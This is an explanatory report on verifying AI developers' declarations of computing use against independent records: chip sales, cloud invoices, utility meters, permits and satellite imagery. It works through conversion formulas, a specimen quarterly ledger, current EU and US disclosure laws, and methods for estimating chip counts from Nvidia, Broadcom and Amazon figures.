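# Checking AI developers' declarations against cloud, chip, power and satellite records

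## What is checked, and how chips, power, money and training convert into one another

Companies that build large AI models need thousands of specialized chips, and governments have taken an interest in what those chips are used for. One way to find out is through a declaration, in which the developer tells an outside overseer, such as a regulator or an auditor, what computing resources it has and what it ran on them. Because the developer writes the declaration and also holds most of the evidence for it, the overseer looks for records that somebody else keeps. Chip makers and their distributors have sales records, cloud companies have invoices and usage logs, utilities have meter readings, and local authorities have permits. Satellites photograph the buildings and, with thermal sensors, record the heat they give off.

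Such records exist because large-scale AI takes so much equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) surveys how governments can use chips to govern AI. It contrasts computing power with AI's other technical ingredients, data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. Thousands of chips in a large data center are harder to hide and easier to count.

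Electricity meters measure kilowatt-hours and invoices record money, so the overseer converts each record into computing capacity to compare it with a declaration. The overseer then subtracts all the work the developer declared, which leaves the residual. Any undeclared work, meaning training or large-scale inference that should have been declared but wasn't, would have to fit within that residual. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this method compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In their version, the data center keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They had treaties between states in mind, but they note that many of the same methods would work for a government regulating its own companies.

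### What developers do with their chips

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on vast amounts of data and adjusting them slightly at each step. This is the most computation-heavy part of developing a model. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, for customers or for the company's own staff. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular model produces an enormous number of answers. Developers also run experiments, many of them small training runs that test an idea before committing months of chip time to it. Experiments and training together make up R&D compute. R&D compute accounted for about half of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains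 how the research group Epoch AI estimates the largest developers' computing use.

No single chip could finish a large training run in a human lifetime, so developers link many chips into a cluster that works as one system. Sastry and colleagues use the word even for chips in different places, but developers usually keep them close together because communicating over distance reduces efficiency.

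The outside records an overseer can find depend on who owns the cluster. OpenAI rents, as of 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic also rents, and in 2025 its main suppliers were Amazon and Google. Both therefore have invoices for the computing they rent. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI belong to larger companies that own chips and allot them a share, so an overseer may find purchase records for the whole parent company but no bill for the laboratory's part. Some purchased chips are also not yet running. Epoch AI assumes that half a quarter to two quarters pass between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center, a delay called the deployment lag.

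Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centers, and it is unclear whether the chips running those models count as the developer's computing. Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for them and booked a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding these chips could change its figures by 10 to 25%. Two honest counts could differ by that much because of this choice alone, so a developer should state in its declaration whether it included them.

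### Known sites and undeclared sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the search for undeclared work into two questions. The first is whether anyone used the known data centers for work missing from the declaration. The second is whether there are undeclared data centers or large, scattered collections of undeclared chips.

Checking a known site and finding an undeclared one call for different work. At a known site, the overseer has a list of chips and tries to account for their hours. An undeclared site has no such list, so the overseer has to start with chips that someone bought or power that someone drew, and look for a quantity that no declared site explains. An undeclared cluster may also stand inside a known data center, in a hall that the operator left off the list. Later technical work has treated the two problems separately. *Fingerprinting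 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier capture and timestamp a fingerprint of all data traffic in and out of a data center, so that the operator can later show that the declared work matches it. This addresses hidden work on a known cluster but not undeclared equipment, and even a perfect version would give no information about a second building.

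Someone could hide a project by using either spare hours at a known site or undeclared chips, so Baker and colleagues conclude that a checking regime is about as strong as its weakest part. A violator could also split the work between the two, keeping each portion too small to stand out. To allow for this, they suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each method at half the overall threshold. Their analysis covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. Meter readings and invoices mainly provide evidence about amounts. Checking whether declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules requires access to models, data and code, so Baker and colleagues treat it separately.

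Checking amounts of chips, power and money matters a good deal when only a few people know about a project. A handful of insiders who control a company's clusters could direct part of them to a project hidden from the rest of the company, including the person who signs the declaration. That person could then sign a false declaration in good faith. Testing the company's public products would not reveal the project, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, such tests miss non-public uses altogether. Employees might report it, and large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of them. But Baker and colleagues also say that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and it is less useful when the group is small and loyal. The project would still occupy chips and draw power, and if the chips were rented, the provider would still charge for them.

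### The conversion formulas

Four formulas connect a training run to the records:

- Total FLOP = number of chips × seconds in use × peak speed × utilization
- IT power = number of chips × watts per chip
- Facility power = IT power × PUE
- Bill = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. People measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, which is the amount of work a customer did over a period. Peak speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second, and describes how much capacity the customer had at a given moment. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud providers apply the first formula to each large customer and compare the result with the hours they billed. The comparison is not exact because a chip-hour can mean one chip in use for an hour or one chip reserved for an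 hour. If failures and restarts take up a tenth of the reserved time, 40 million working chip-hours appear on the invoice as more than 44 million.

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specification. Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, has a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second on low-precision 8-bit numbers. The common unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is the number of H100s that would have the same peak 8-bit speed. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66.

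Utilization, the share of peak speed that a workload achieves, is the least certain term in these conversions. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the programmers' skill, with about 50% common in training. They also warn that there are two ways to count operations. During training, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. A count of everything the chip does includes these repeated operations, but a count of the operations the model itself requires does not. If a declaration uses one count and an overseer's measurement uses the other, the two will differ even if the developer has not hidden any work.

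The number of chip-hours left unexplained also depends on the utilization the overseer assumes. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 FLOP and records show 50 million H100-hours. The run accounts for 40 million of those hours at 35% utilization, but only 28 million at 50%, which leaves 22 million unexplained. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilization, so that a developer cannot gain hidden hours by being more efficient than the overseer thought. This causes false alarms, because an honest developer with mediocre software will appear to have unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the overseer use a figure achievable in practice and, if necessary, help the developer reach it.

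The watts in the second formula have to cover more than the chip. An H100 is rated at 700 W, but its server also contains ordinary processors, storage and network cards, and switches connect the servers. IT power is the draw of all this equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI counts 1,275 W of server power per H100 and adds 14% for equipment outside the server, which makes 1,453 W. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to a dataset on large clusters, instead multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 to cover both servers and network, which gives about 1,274 W.

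Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. It can mean an average over a year or the ratio at full load, called the peak here. The overseer should use the average with a year's electricity consumption and the peak with the size of a grid connection. Epoch AI cites an average of 1.14 for specialized AI facilities in 2023 and uses a peak of 1.4 in a breakdown of power use in frontier data centers. That breakdown, which is based on the GB200, multiplies the chip's power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the building, or 2.44 in all. The chips therefore account for about 41% of the site's power, and an overseer who divided the site's total by the rating on the chip's data sheet would count more than twice as many chips as there are. The utility's meter may also miss on-site generation, which is power made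 at or beside the data center that does not pass through the meter.

The fourth formula applies to rented chips. For owned chips, the matching record is a purchase. Epoch AI estimates the cost of a cluster by multiplying the list price of its chips by 1.64 for the servers around them, 1.23 for the network between servers, and 0.85 for a bulk discount, which comes to about 1.7 times the list price.

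### One training run in every unit

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is a convenient example because US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report runs above that size (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026).

An H100 running at 35% of its peak 8-bit speed performs 0.35 × 1,979 trillion, or about 693 trillion, FLOP per second, which is 2.49 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 40.1 million chip-hours. Finishing it in 100 days (2,400 hours) requires about 16,700 chips, close to the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a frontier-scale model of 2024.

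At 1,453 W each, 16,700 chips draw 24.3 MW of IT power and use 58 GWh over 2,400 hours. These figures are for equipment at its rated maximum, so real consumption would be somewhat lower. The whole facility uses 66 GWh at the average PUE of 1.14 and needs a 34 MW supply at the peak PUE of 1.4.

The run's cost depends on when the developer signed the contract. Epoch AI assumes that large buyers paid about $2.00 an hour in 2024 and $1.30 in 2025, which would put the cost at about $80 million and $52 million respectively. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which would bring the cost to $94 million. By early September 2026, the hourly price on the trading platform Ornn had reached $3.28, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to the Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아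 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The same run would cost $132 million at that price.

An overseer who has an invoice total but no unit price may be unable to tell whether the customer could have passed the old threshold. Running the last formula backwards, we find that $100 million buys 77 million H100-hours at $1.30 an hour, enough for 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilization. At $3.28 an hour, it buys 30 million hours, enough for 0.76 × 10^26 FLOP.

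### Other arithmetic, other chips

The power figures vary just as much with the chip and the numerical precision. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is half its peak in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The table shows the same run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days on different chips and at different precisions, assuming 35% of peak speed in each case. The power and price inputs come from Epoch AI.

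| Chip and arithmetic | Chip-hours | Chips for 100 days | IT power | IT energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 40.1 million | 16,700 | 24.3 MW | 58 GWh |
| H100, 16-bit | 80.2 million | 33,400 | 48.6 MW | 117 GWh |
| GB200, 8-bit | 15.9 million | 6,600 | 13.8 MW | 33 GWh |
| Trainium2, 8-bit | 61.1 million | 25,500 | 22.2 MW | 53 GWh |

The utilization in the 16-bit row is a little low, because developers often get nearer to the peak when training in 16 bits. At 50% utilization, the run takes 56 million chip-hours and 34 MW. The first row holds only if the developer did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, because 35% of the 8-bit peak is the same speed as 70% of the 16-bit peak, which is well above what is common. A utilization figure can be wrong by a factor of two if the developer doesn't state the precision of the arithmetic.

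Newer chips do more computation per watt. The GB200 cluster needs 57% of the H100 cluster's power for the same run. An overseer who measured 24.3 MW of IT power and assumed the building held H100s, when it held GB200s, would miss capacity for another 0.76 × 10^26 FLOP in those 100 days. The cost of a run varies less than its power between chip generations, at least when the contracts date from the same time, because customers pay roughly for speed. At August 2025 prices of $3.30 an hour for a GB200 and $1.30 for an H100, the run costs $52 million on either chip.

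All of these quantities are small compared with a leading developer's total. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval (the range it gives a 90% chance of containing the true value) of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 16,700 H100e for 100 days, which is about 1% of that capacity, or all of the capacity for 23 hours. The 90% interval is more than fifty times as wide as those 16,700 H100e.

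## Getting a declaration that can be checked, and access to the records

Even with good outside records, an overseer needs a declaration to compare them with. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check each other's compliance with AI treaties. It concludes that a state watching from outside can learn in broad terms what another has invested in chips and power, but cannot reliably learn in detail what the chips computed. An overseer watching a company is in much the same position, so the developer has to declare how it used its chips, in enough detail that a false entry would conflict with a record someone else keeps.

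### What the declaration has to contain

Suppose a developer declares only that it trained a new model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Chip sellers and utilities don't record FLOP, so the overseer has nothing to compare the figure with.

A checkable declaration starts with the developer's computing capacity. It lists the address of every site, the company that provides the site, the type and number of chips, and the dates the chips went into and out of use. The overseer can use the address to find the right electricity meter and satellite image, and the provider's name to find the right invoice. Without the dates, an overseer comparing chip sales with chips in use could mistake an ordinary delay in deployment for concealment.

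The declaration then divides the chip-hours at each site among workloads, and these must add up to the site's capacity. The developer therefore also has to report hours that produced nothing it could sell or publish, including failed runs and idle time. It must list experiments, internal inference and capacity sublet to others on separate lines. If the developer leaves these hours out, an honest declaration has a large gap, and the overseer can't tell it from a gap that hides a training run.

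Here is a specimen ledger from an invented developer for the first quarter of 2026, beginning with its capacity:

| Location | Provider | Chips | Dates | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | Cloud company | 20,000 H100 | In use January 1 to March 31 | 43.2 million |
| Site B | Owned | 10,000 GB200 | In use February 15 to March 31 | 10.8 million |
| Warehouse | Owned | 4,000 GB200 | Delivered March 20, not installed | 0 |

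The second part shows what the developer did with those hours, in millions:

| Use | Site A, H100-hours | Site B, GB200-hours | Total, H100e-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, new model | 24.0 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Failed and abandoned runs | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Experiments | 6.0 | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| Inference for customers | 4.8 | 5.4 | 18.5 |
| Internal inference | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Sublet to another company | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
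| Idle or under repair | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Total | 43.2 | 10.8 | 70.5 |

The final training run uses only 34% of the total. An overseer who knew only the developer's capacity and the size of that run could not account for the remaining 46.5 million H100e-hours, which at 35% utilization are enough for another 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP.

Outside records are better for checking the totals in this ledger than for checking how the developer divided them. The cloud company's invoice should match the 43.2 million hours at Site A, and the company that sublet part of Site B should have a matching bill. Sales figures allow a rough check on inference for customers. Nobody outside the company has a matching record for failed runs, experiments, internal inference or idle time, which together come to 25.5 million H100e-hours. The developer should therefore keep the logs that support those figures, so that an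 inspector can open them if a total looks wrong.

A large training run typically takes two to six months, so it will often span more than one quarter. A quarterly ledger therefore needs to give each run a name and a cumulative total that carry over to the next quarter.

A ledger like this contains quantities, which are much less sensitive than the contents of the registry that Scher and Thiergart describe for treaties. That registry would hold saved copies of the model's weights, the data, the settings and everything else needed to repeat a training run, and they propose opening it only under strict security. Competitors would still like to see the ledger, so the overseer would have to keep it confidential.

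An overseer could also ask for a forecast of how large a training run will be. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) favor notification when the developer commits resources to the main run, a few days to two weeks before it starts. By then the developer can estimate the run's size because it knows the cluster, the expected utilization, and the shortest and longest time the run could take. The overseer can later compare this forecast with the ledger and ask about any large difference.

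### Why honest figures disagree

Even a complete and truthful ledger won't match every measurement, because the computation in a training run can legitimately be counted in more than one way. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a data center operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator left out the 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP used to recompute results that had been discarded to save memory.

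The choice of count changes the utilization but not the chip-hours. If the H100s achieved 35% of their peak 8-bit speed on operations the model required, they achieved 52.5% on all operations, and the run took about 4.0 million chip-hours. An overseer who divided the declared 10^25 FLOP by the speed at 52.5% utilization would expect only 2.7 million chip-hours, and the other 1.3 million would look like undeclared work. If the overseer instead allowed for recomputation that didn't happen, the developer could hide undeclared work in the extra chip-hours. Each training line should therefore give both counts, or one count and the amount of recomputation.

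There are also two ways to estimate the count. The hardware-based method multiplies chips, time, peak speed and utilization, as in the first of the conversion formulas. The parameter-based method uses the design of the model:

FLOP = 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each piece of text), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. In the specimen, a model with 500 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would require 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware method gives the same total for 24.0 million H100-hours at 35% utilization.

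That agreement depends heavily on the utilization figure. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as typical for large models. At those rates, 24.0 million H100-hours could correspond to anywhere from 3.4 × 10^25 to 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, so the same ledger entry could be above or below a 10^26 threshold. Asking for N and D as well as the chip-hours narrows the range, if the developer reports them truthfully.

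Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, and they note that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That tolerance is far too loose for finding a residual, though it may suit a regulator who wants to know which models belong above a threshold. Applied to the specimen's main run, it would cover more computing than the developer had in the whole quarter. Erben and colleagues also suggest settling on the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that leans toward the smaller one. If one estimate included the recomputation in the Scher and Thiergart example and the other didn't, the harmonic mean would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches neither count. An overseer who is accounting for hours should keep the two figures separate.

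The definition of training computation can exclude more hours than either method of measurement. The EU AI Act sets its threshold by the "cumulative" computation used for training, and Erben and colleagues propose counting only what contributes directly to the final model. They would count fine-tuning and computation that depends on the model's current state, such as generating answers during reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs). They would normally exclude failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models, and inference used to produce reusable synthetic training data.

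Excluding synthetic data is reasonable because a developer might generate a hundred answers and keep only the best one, or reuse the same data for several models. But generating the data still uses chips, so a developer who followed this definition exactly could report a correct figure for its model and leave millions of chip-hours unmentioned. The overseer should therefore ask for the legal figure and the ledger separately.

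### What developers must declare now

No law discussed here requires a ledger of this kind.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a declaration that can be checked. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose systemic risk, and Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets that threshold or the developer knows that it will. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models of any size must also keep technical documentation. Annex XI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires this documentation to include the computational resources used for training (for example in FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

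The energy figure may not be independent evidence of the computing figure. Annex XI allows a developer that doesn't know the energy consumption to base it on the computational resources used. If the developer does this, the two figures will agree even if both are wrong. An overseer should ask whether the energy figure was metered or calculated from the computing figure.

The Commission's AI Office receives this documentation only when it asks. The transparency chapter of the voluntary code for general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), limits requests to items strictly necessary for the office's tasks at the time, and the recipients must keep them confidential. Article 91 adds a power to request documents and information, which Erben and colleagues think the regulator could use to obtain the inputs for both methods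 of estimating FLOP. That would fill several of the ledger's columns for one model, but it would not account for the rest of the developer's chips, because the duties apply to individual models.

California's law has a higher threshold and requires less information about computing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to state the amount of training compute, although the developer must know it to tell whether the law applies.

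"Deploy" in this law means making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company does not trigger a transparency report. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries could alert the state to a powerful internal model, but only if the people who write them know about it. They do not include a chip-hour figure that an overseer could compare with billing records.

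New York's law uses the same definition of a frontier model and will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

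Under the same section, the statement must contain all the information the office requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, so the office might be able to obtain a ledger by adding sites, chip counts and chip-hours to its form. Developers could object that a section about identity and ownership was never meant to cover these items, which the statute doesn't mention. A ledger renewed every two years would also be too old to compare with most bills.

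At the federal level, the executive order of June 2026 concerns the cyber capabilities of individual models. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that confidentiality and intellectual property protections cover the access. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Testing a model this way can show what it can do, but it doesn't give the government an account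 of the developer's other chips.

Executive Order 14110, an earlier US order that is no longer in force, came closer to covering computing capacity. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, as well as the existence and location of clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. That peak equals about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision, or twice as many at 16-bit. A company could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days with 16,700 H100s, well below the cluster threshold, so it might have had to report the run but not the cluster.

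For now, an overseer who wants a full ledger has to negotiate for it, write it into a contract or license, or obtain new legislation. The EU's documentation and the American risk reports are still useful as cross-checks. If a developer's training figure in its ledger differs from the one it gave the AI Office, it should be able to explain the difference.

### Who holds the other records

The power to question a developer doesn't automatically extend to its suppliers. Article 91 of the AI Act, for example, applies to the model's provider, not to a cloud company that only rents out the chips. In California and New York, the attorney general can seek civil penalties and might be able to subpoena a supplier's records during an investigation. Routinely comparing declarations with suppliers' records requires more dependable access to those records.

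*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that cloud companies already collect billing information and basic technical data about their customers' use of hardware. It proposes that governments make these companies record keepers and verifiers for AI regulation, much as banks must identify customers and keep records to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 took a step in this direction by calling on US cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any training of highly capable models, but that duty did not cover domestic customers.

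European regulators also have to deal with the location of data centers, about 75% of which are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore expect that compulsory access would require either applying EU law abroad or cooperating with other governments. They suggest a voluntary alternative, in which the developer asks its cloud company for the data and presents it as proof of compliance. It would be safer for the developer to sign a standing authorization and have the cloud company send the records directly to the overseer. Utilities and chip sellers could send their records under the same kind of authorization.

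The table compares the main records by access and independence.

| Record | Holder | Route to access | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers, server makers, distributors | Buyer's consent or a new disclosure duty | Usually good; weaker if the developer's parent designs the chips |
| Cloud invoices and usage logs | Cloud companies | Customer's consent or a record-keeping law | Mixed; none if one company owns both the laboratory and the cloud |
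| Electricity readings | Utilities | Customer's consent or a legal order, since utilities generally keep readings confidential | Good for power that passes through the utility's meter |
| Permits | Local and environmental authorities | Public files or a records request | Good custody, but the applicant usually supplies the figures |
| Satellite and thermal images | Image companies and space agencies | Purchase or free download | Good |
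| Cluster logs and purchase files | The developer | Request under Article 91 in the EU; elsewhere mostly consent | None |

A record's independence from the developer depends on who supplied the information as well as who keeps the record. A permit sits in a government file that the developer can't quietly change, but the generator capacity stated in it may come from the developer's own application. By contrast, a utility measures electricity use with its own meter.

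The independence of cloud companies is the hardest to judge. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each has a financial interest in a customer whose records it holds. But a cloud company that helped hide a large project would have to omit the revenue from its accounts or mislabel it, and its auditors might notice. I would therefore give more weight to an invoice that agrees with the cloud company's audited revenue than to a usage report prepared for the overseer.

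Google, Meta and SpaceXAI supply their own laboratories with chips. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by labeling such use internal. But even if the company keeps the required records, the overseer is checking its declaration against its own records. Erben and colleagues likewise expect cloud data to be less valuable when the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated. The overseer then has to rely more on chip sellers, utilities and satellite images. Those sources mostly describe the parent company as a whole, so the overseer still has to trust the company's figure for the laboratory's share.

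How a record reaches the overseer also matters when only a few insiders know about a project. The people who run the clusters may be able to edit the usage logs behind the declaration, but they are much less likely to control a cloud company's billing department or a utility's meter readings. If the cloud company and the utility send their records directly to the overseer, the insiders can't change them on the way.

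## Using chip sales and shipment records to estimate a developer's hardware

Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, so their sales records are a good place to look for hardware missing from a declaration, whether the developer owns the chips or rents them from a cloud company. An overseer who can see the invoices can count the chips. Otherwise, the overseer has to estimate the number from published accounts, as Epoch AI does for the whole industry.

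### From the factory to the data center

Each step in making, selling and shipping an advanced AI chip leaves a record. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the silicon for most of these chips and mounts it next to stacks of memory, a step called packaging. The chip's designer, such as Nvidia, sells the packaged chip, often to a company like Dell or Supermicro that builds it into a server and ships the server to a data center.

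| Step | Record | Useful contents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | TSMC's output for each chip designer | A ceiling on the chips the designer could have sold | The buyers |
| Sale | Seller's invoice | Chip type, number, price, immediate buyer | The final owner, if the buyer is a server maker or reseller |
| Server assembly | Server maker's shipping list | Serial numbers and delivery address | Any later move |
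| Border crossing | Customs entry | Date, value, importer, countries | Usually the exact chip |
| Installation | Data center's equipment register | Location and first day of use | Independent confirmation, since the operator keeps it |

Epoch AI's packaging data assigns materials to the quarter when TSMC used them, which comes before the quarter of the sale (*AI chip components documentation*). An overseer who compared packaging and sales for the same quarter would therefore find a gap even if every chip reached an honest buyer.

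Customs codes cover broad categories of goods, so customs records are more useful for following a known shipment than for estimating how many chips a company has. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses one code as a stand-in for AI chips and another for servers. World imports under the chip code came to $304 billion in 2023, while Nvidia's revenue from data center computing was only $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that covers most of 2023. Most of the goods under that code must therefore have been other processors. Adding the two codes together can also count a chip twice if it crosses one border as a component and another inside a server.

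### Turning Nvidia's revenue into a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data explains how to use revenue to estimate the number of chips sold.

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's compute revenue, which is its data center revenue excluding network equipment. This was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide the rest among chip types. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation of chips used in the GB200, for the quarter ending in January 2025.

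Dividing the revenue by the price per chip gives the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia earned between $33,000 and $42,000 in compute revenue for each GB200, so $11 billion corresponds to between 262,000 and 333,000 chips. The price is hard to determine because Nvidia also sells chips inside complete systems. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a rack of 72 GB200s at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, but that includes network equipment and other parts. An overseer who divided the invoice total for one such rack by $37,000 would count about 90 chips instead of 72.

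Epoch AI gets its estimate and 90% interval by repeating the calculation many times with prices and shares drawn at random from their plausible ranges. In most of these intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because a Blackwell counts as two and a half Hoppers, the model's total computing capacity was too low by the equivalent of about 0.9 million H100s. That is a good result for an estimate of the whole market, but the missing capacity is enough for more than fifty clusters of the size needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days.

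Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwells, but Nvidia was counting pieces of silicon, and each package contains two. An overseer comparing a seller's figure with a declaration should first check that both count the same thing.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns the designs into finished products and orders them from TSMC. The relevant sales are therefore Broadcom's sales to Google. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025, of which roughly 65% came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google.

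No price list exists for TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

Price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's middle estimates are $2,700 for the TPU v5e, $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the v7.

The result also depends on when production switched from one version to the next. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 v5e chips or 244,000 v6e chips, but the v6e chips have three times the total computing capacity. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the timing of these switches and about Broadcom's margins. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and their estimated computing capacity by 36%. An overseer who could get Broadcom's invoices would be able to settle both the timing and the margins.

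The number of Amazon's Trainium chips is harder to estimate because Amazon designs them through a subsidiary and keeps them in its own data centers, so there are no quarterly sales figures from which to calculate it. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It started with two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, where satellite images and company statements suggested there were about 1 million chips. To estimate the total, it guessed what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at those sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. Epoch AI wrote in a note in the data at the time that it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

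On February 5, 2026, Amazon told investors that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to match in March, after overestimating by 1.1 million chips, or about 0.7 million H100e. A year before Amazon's disclosure, the bank Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025 alone, which was consistent with Amazon's figure. That forecast was closer than Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which used guesses to scale up a count of chips at two sites. Amazon's figure is still uncertain because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and Epoch AI suggests allowing for an error of about 10%.

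### Allocating the chips to owners

An industry-wide chip total can help check a developer's declaration once it is divided among owners. TPUs are counted as Google's and Trainium chips as Amazon's, but this will become less accurate for TPUs as Broadcom sells them to other customers such as Anthropic.

For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip owners data starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies and checks the result against their capital spending. It estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7 to 8%.

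These companies also get a discount, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If *h* is their combined share of the market and *d* is the discount, the correction is:

Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10%, they get 3 to 6% more chips than their spending would suggest.

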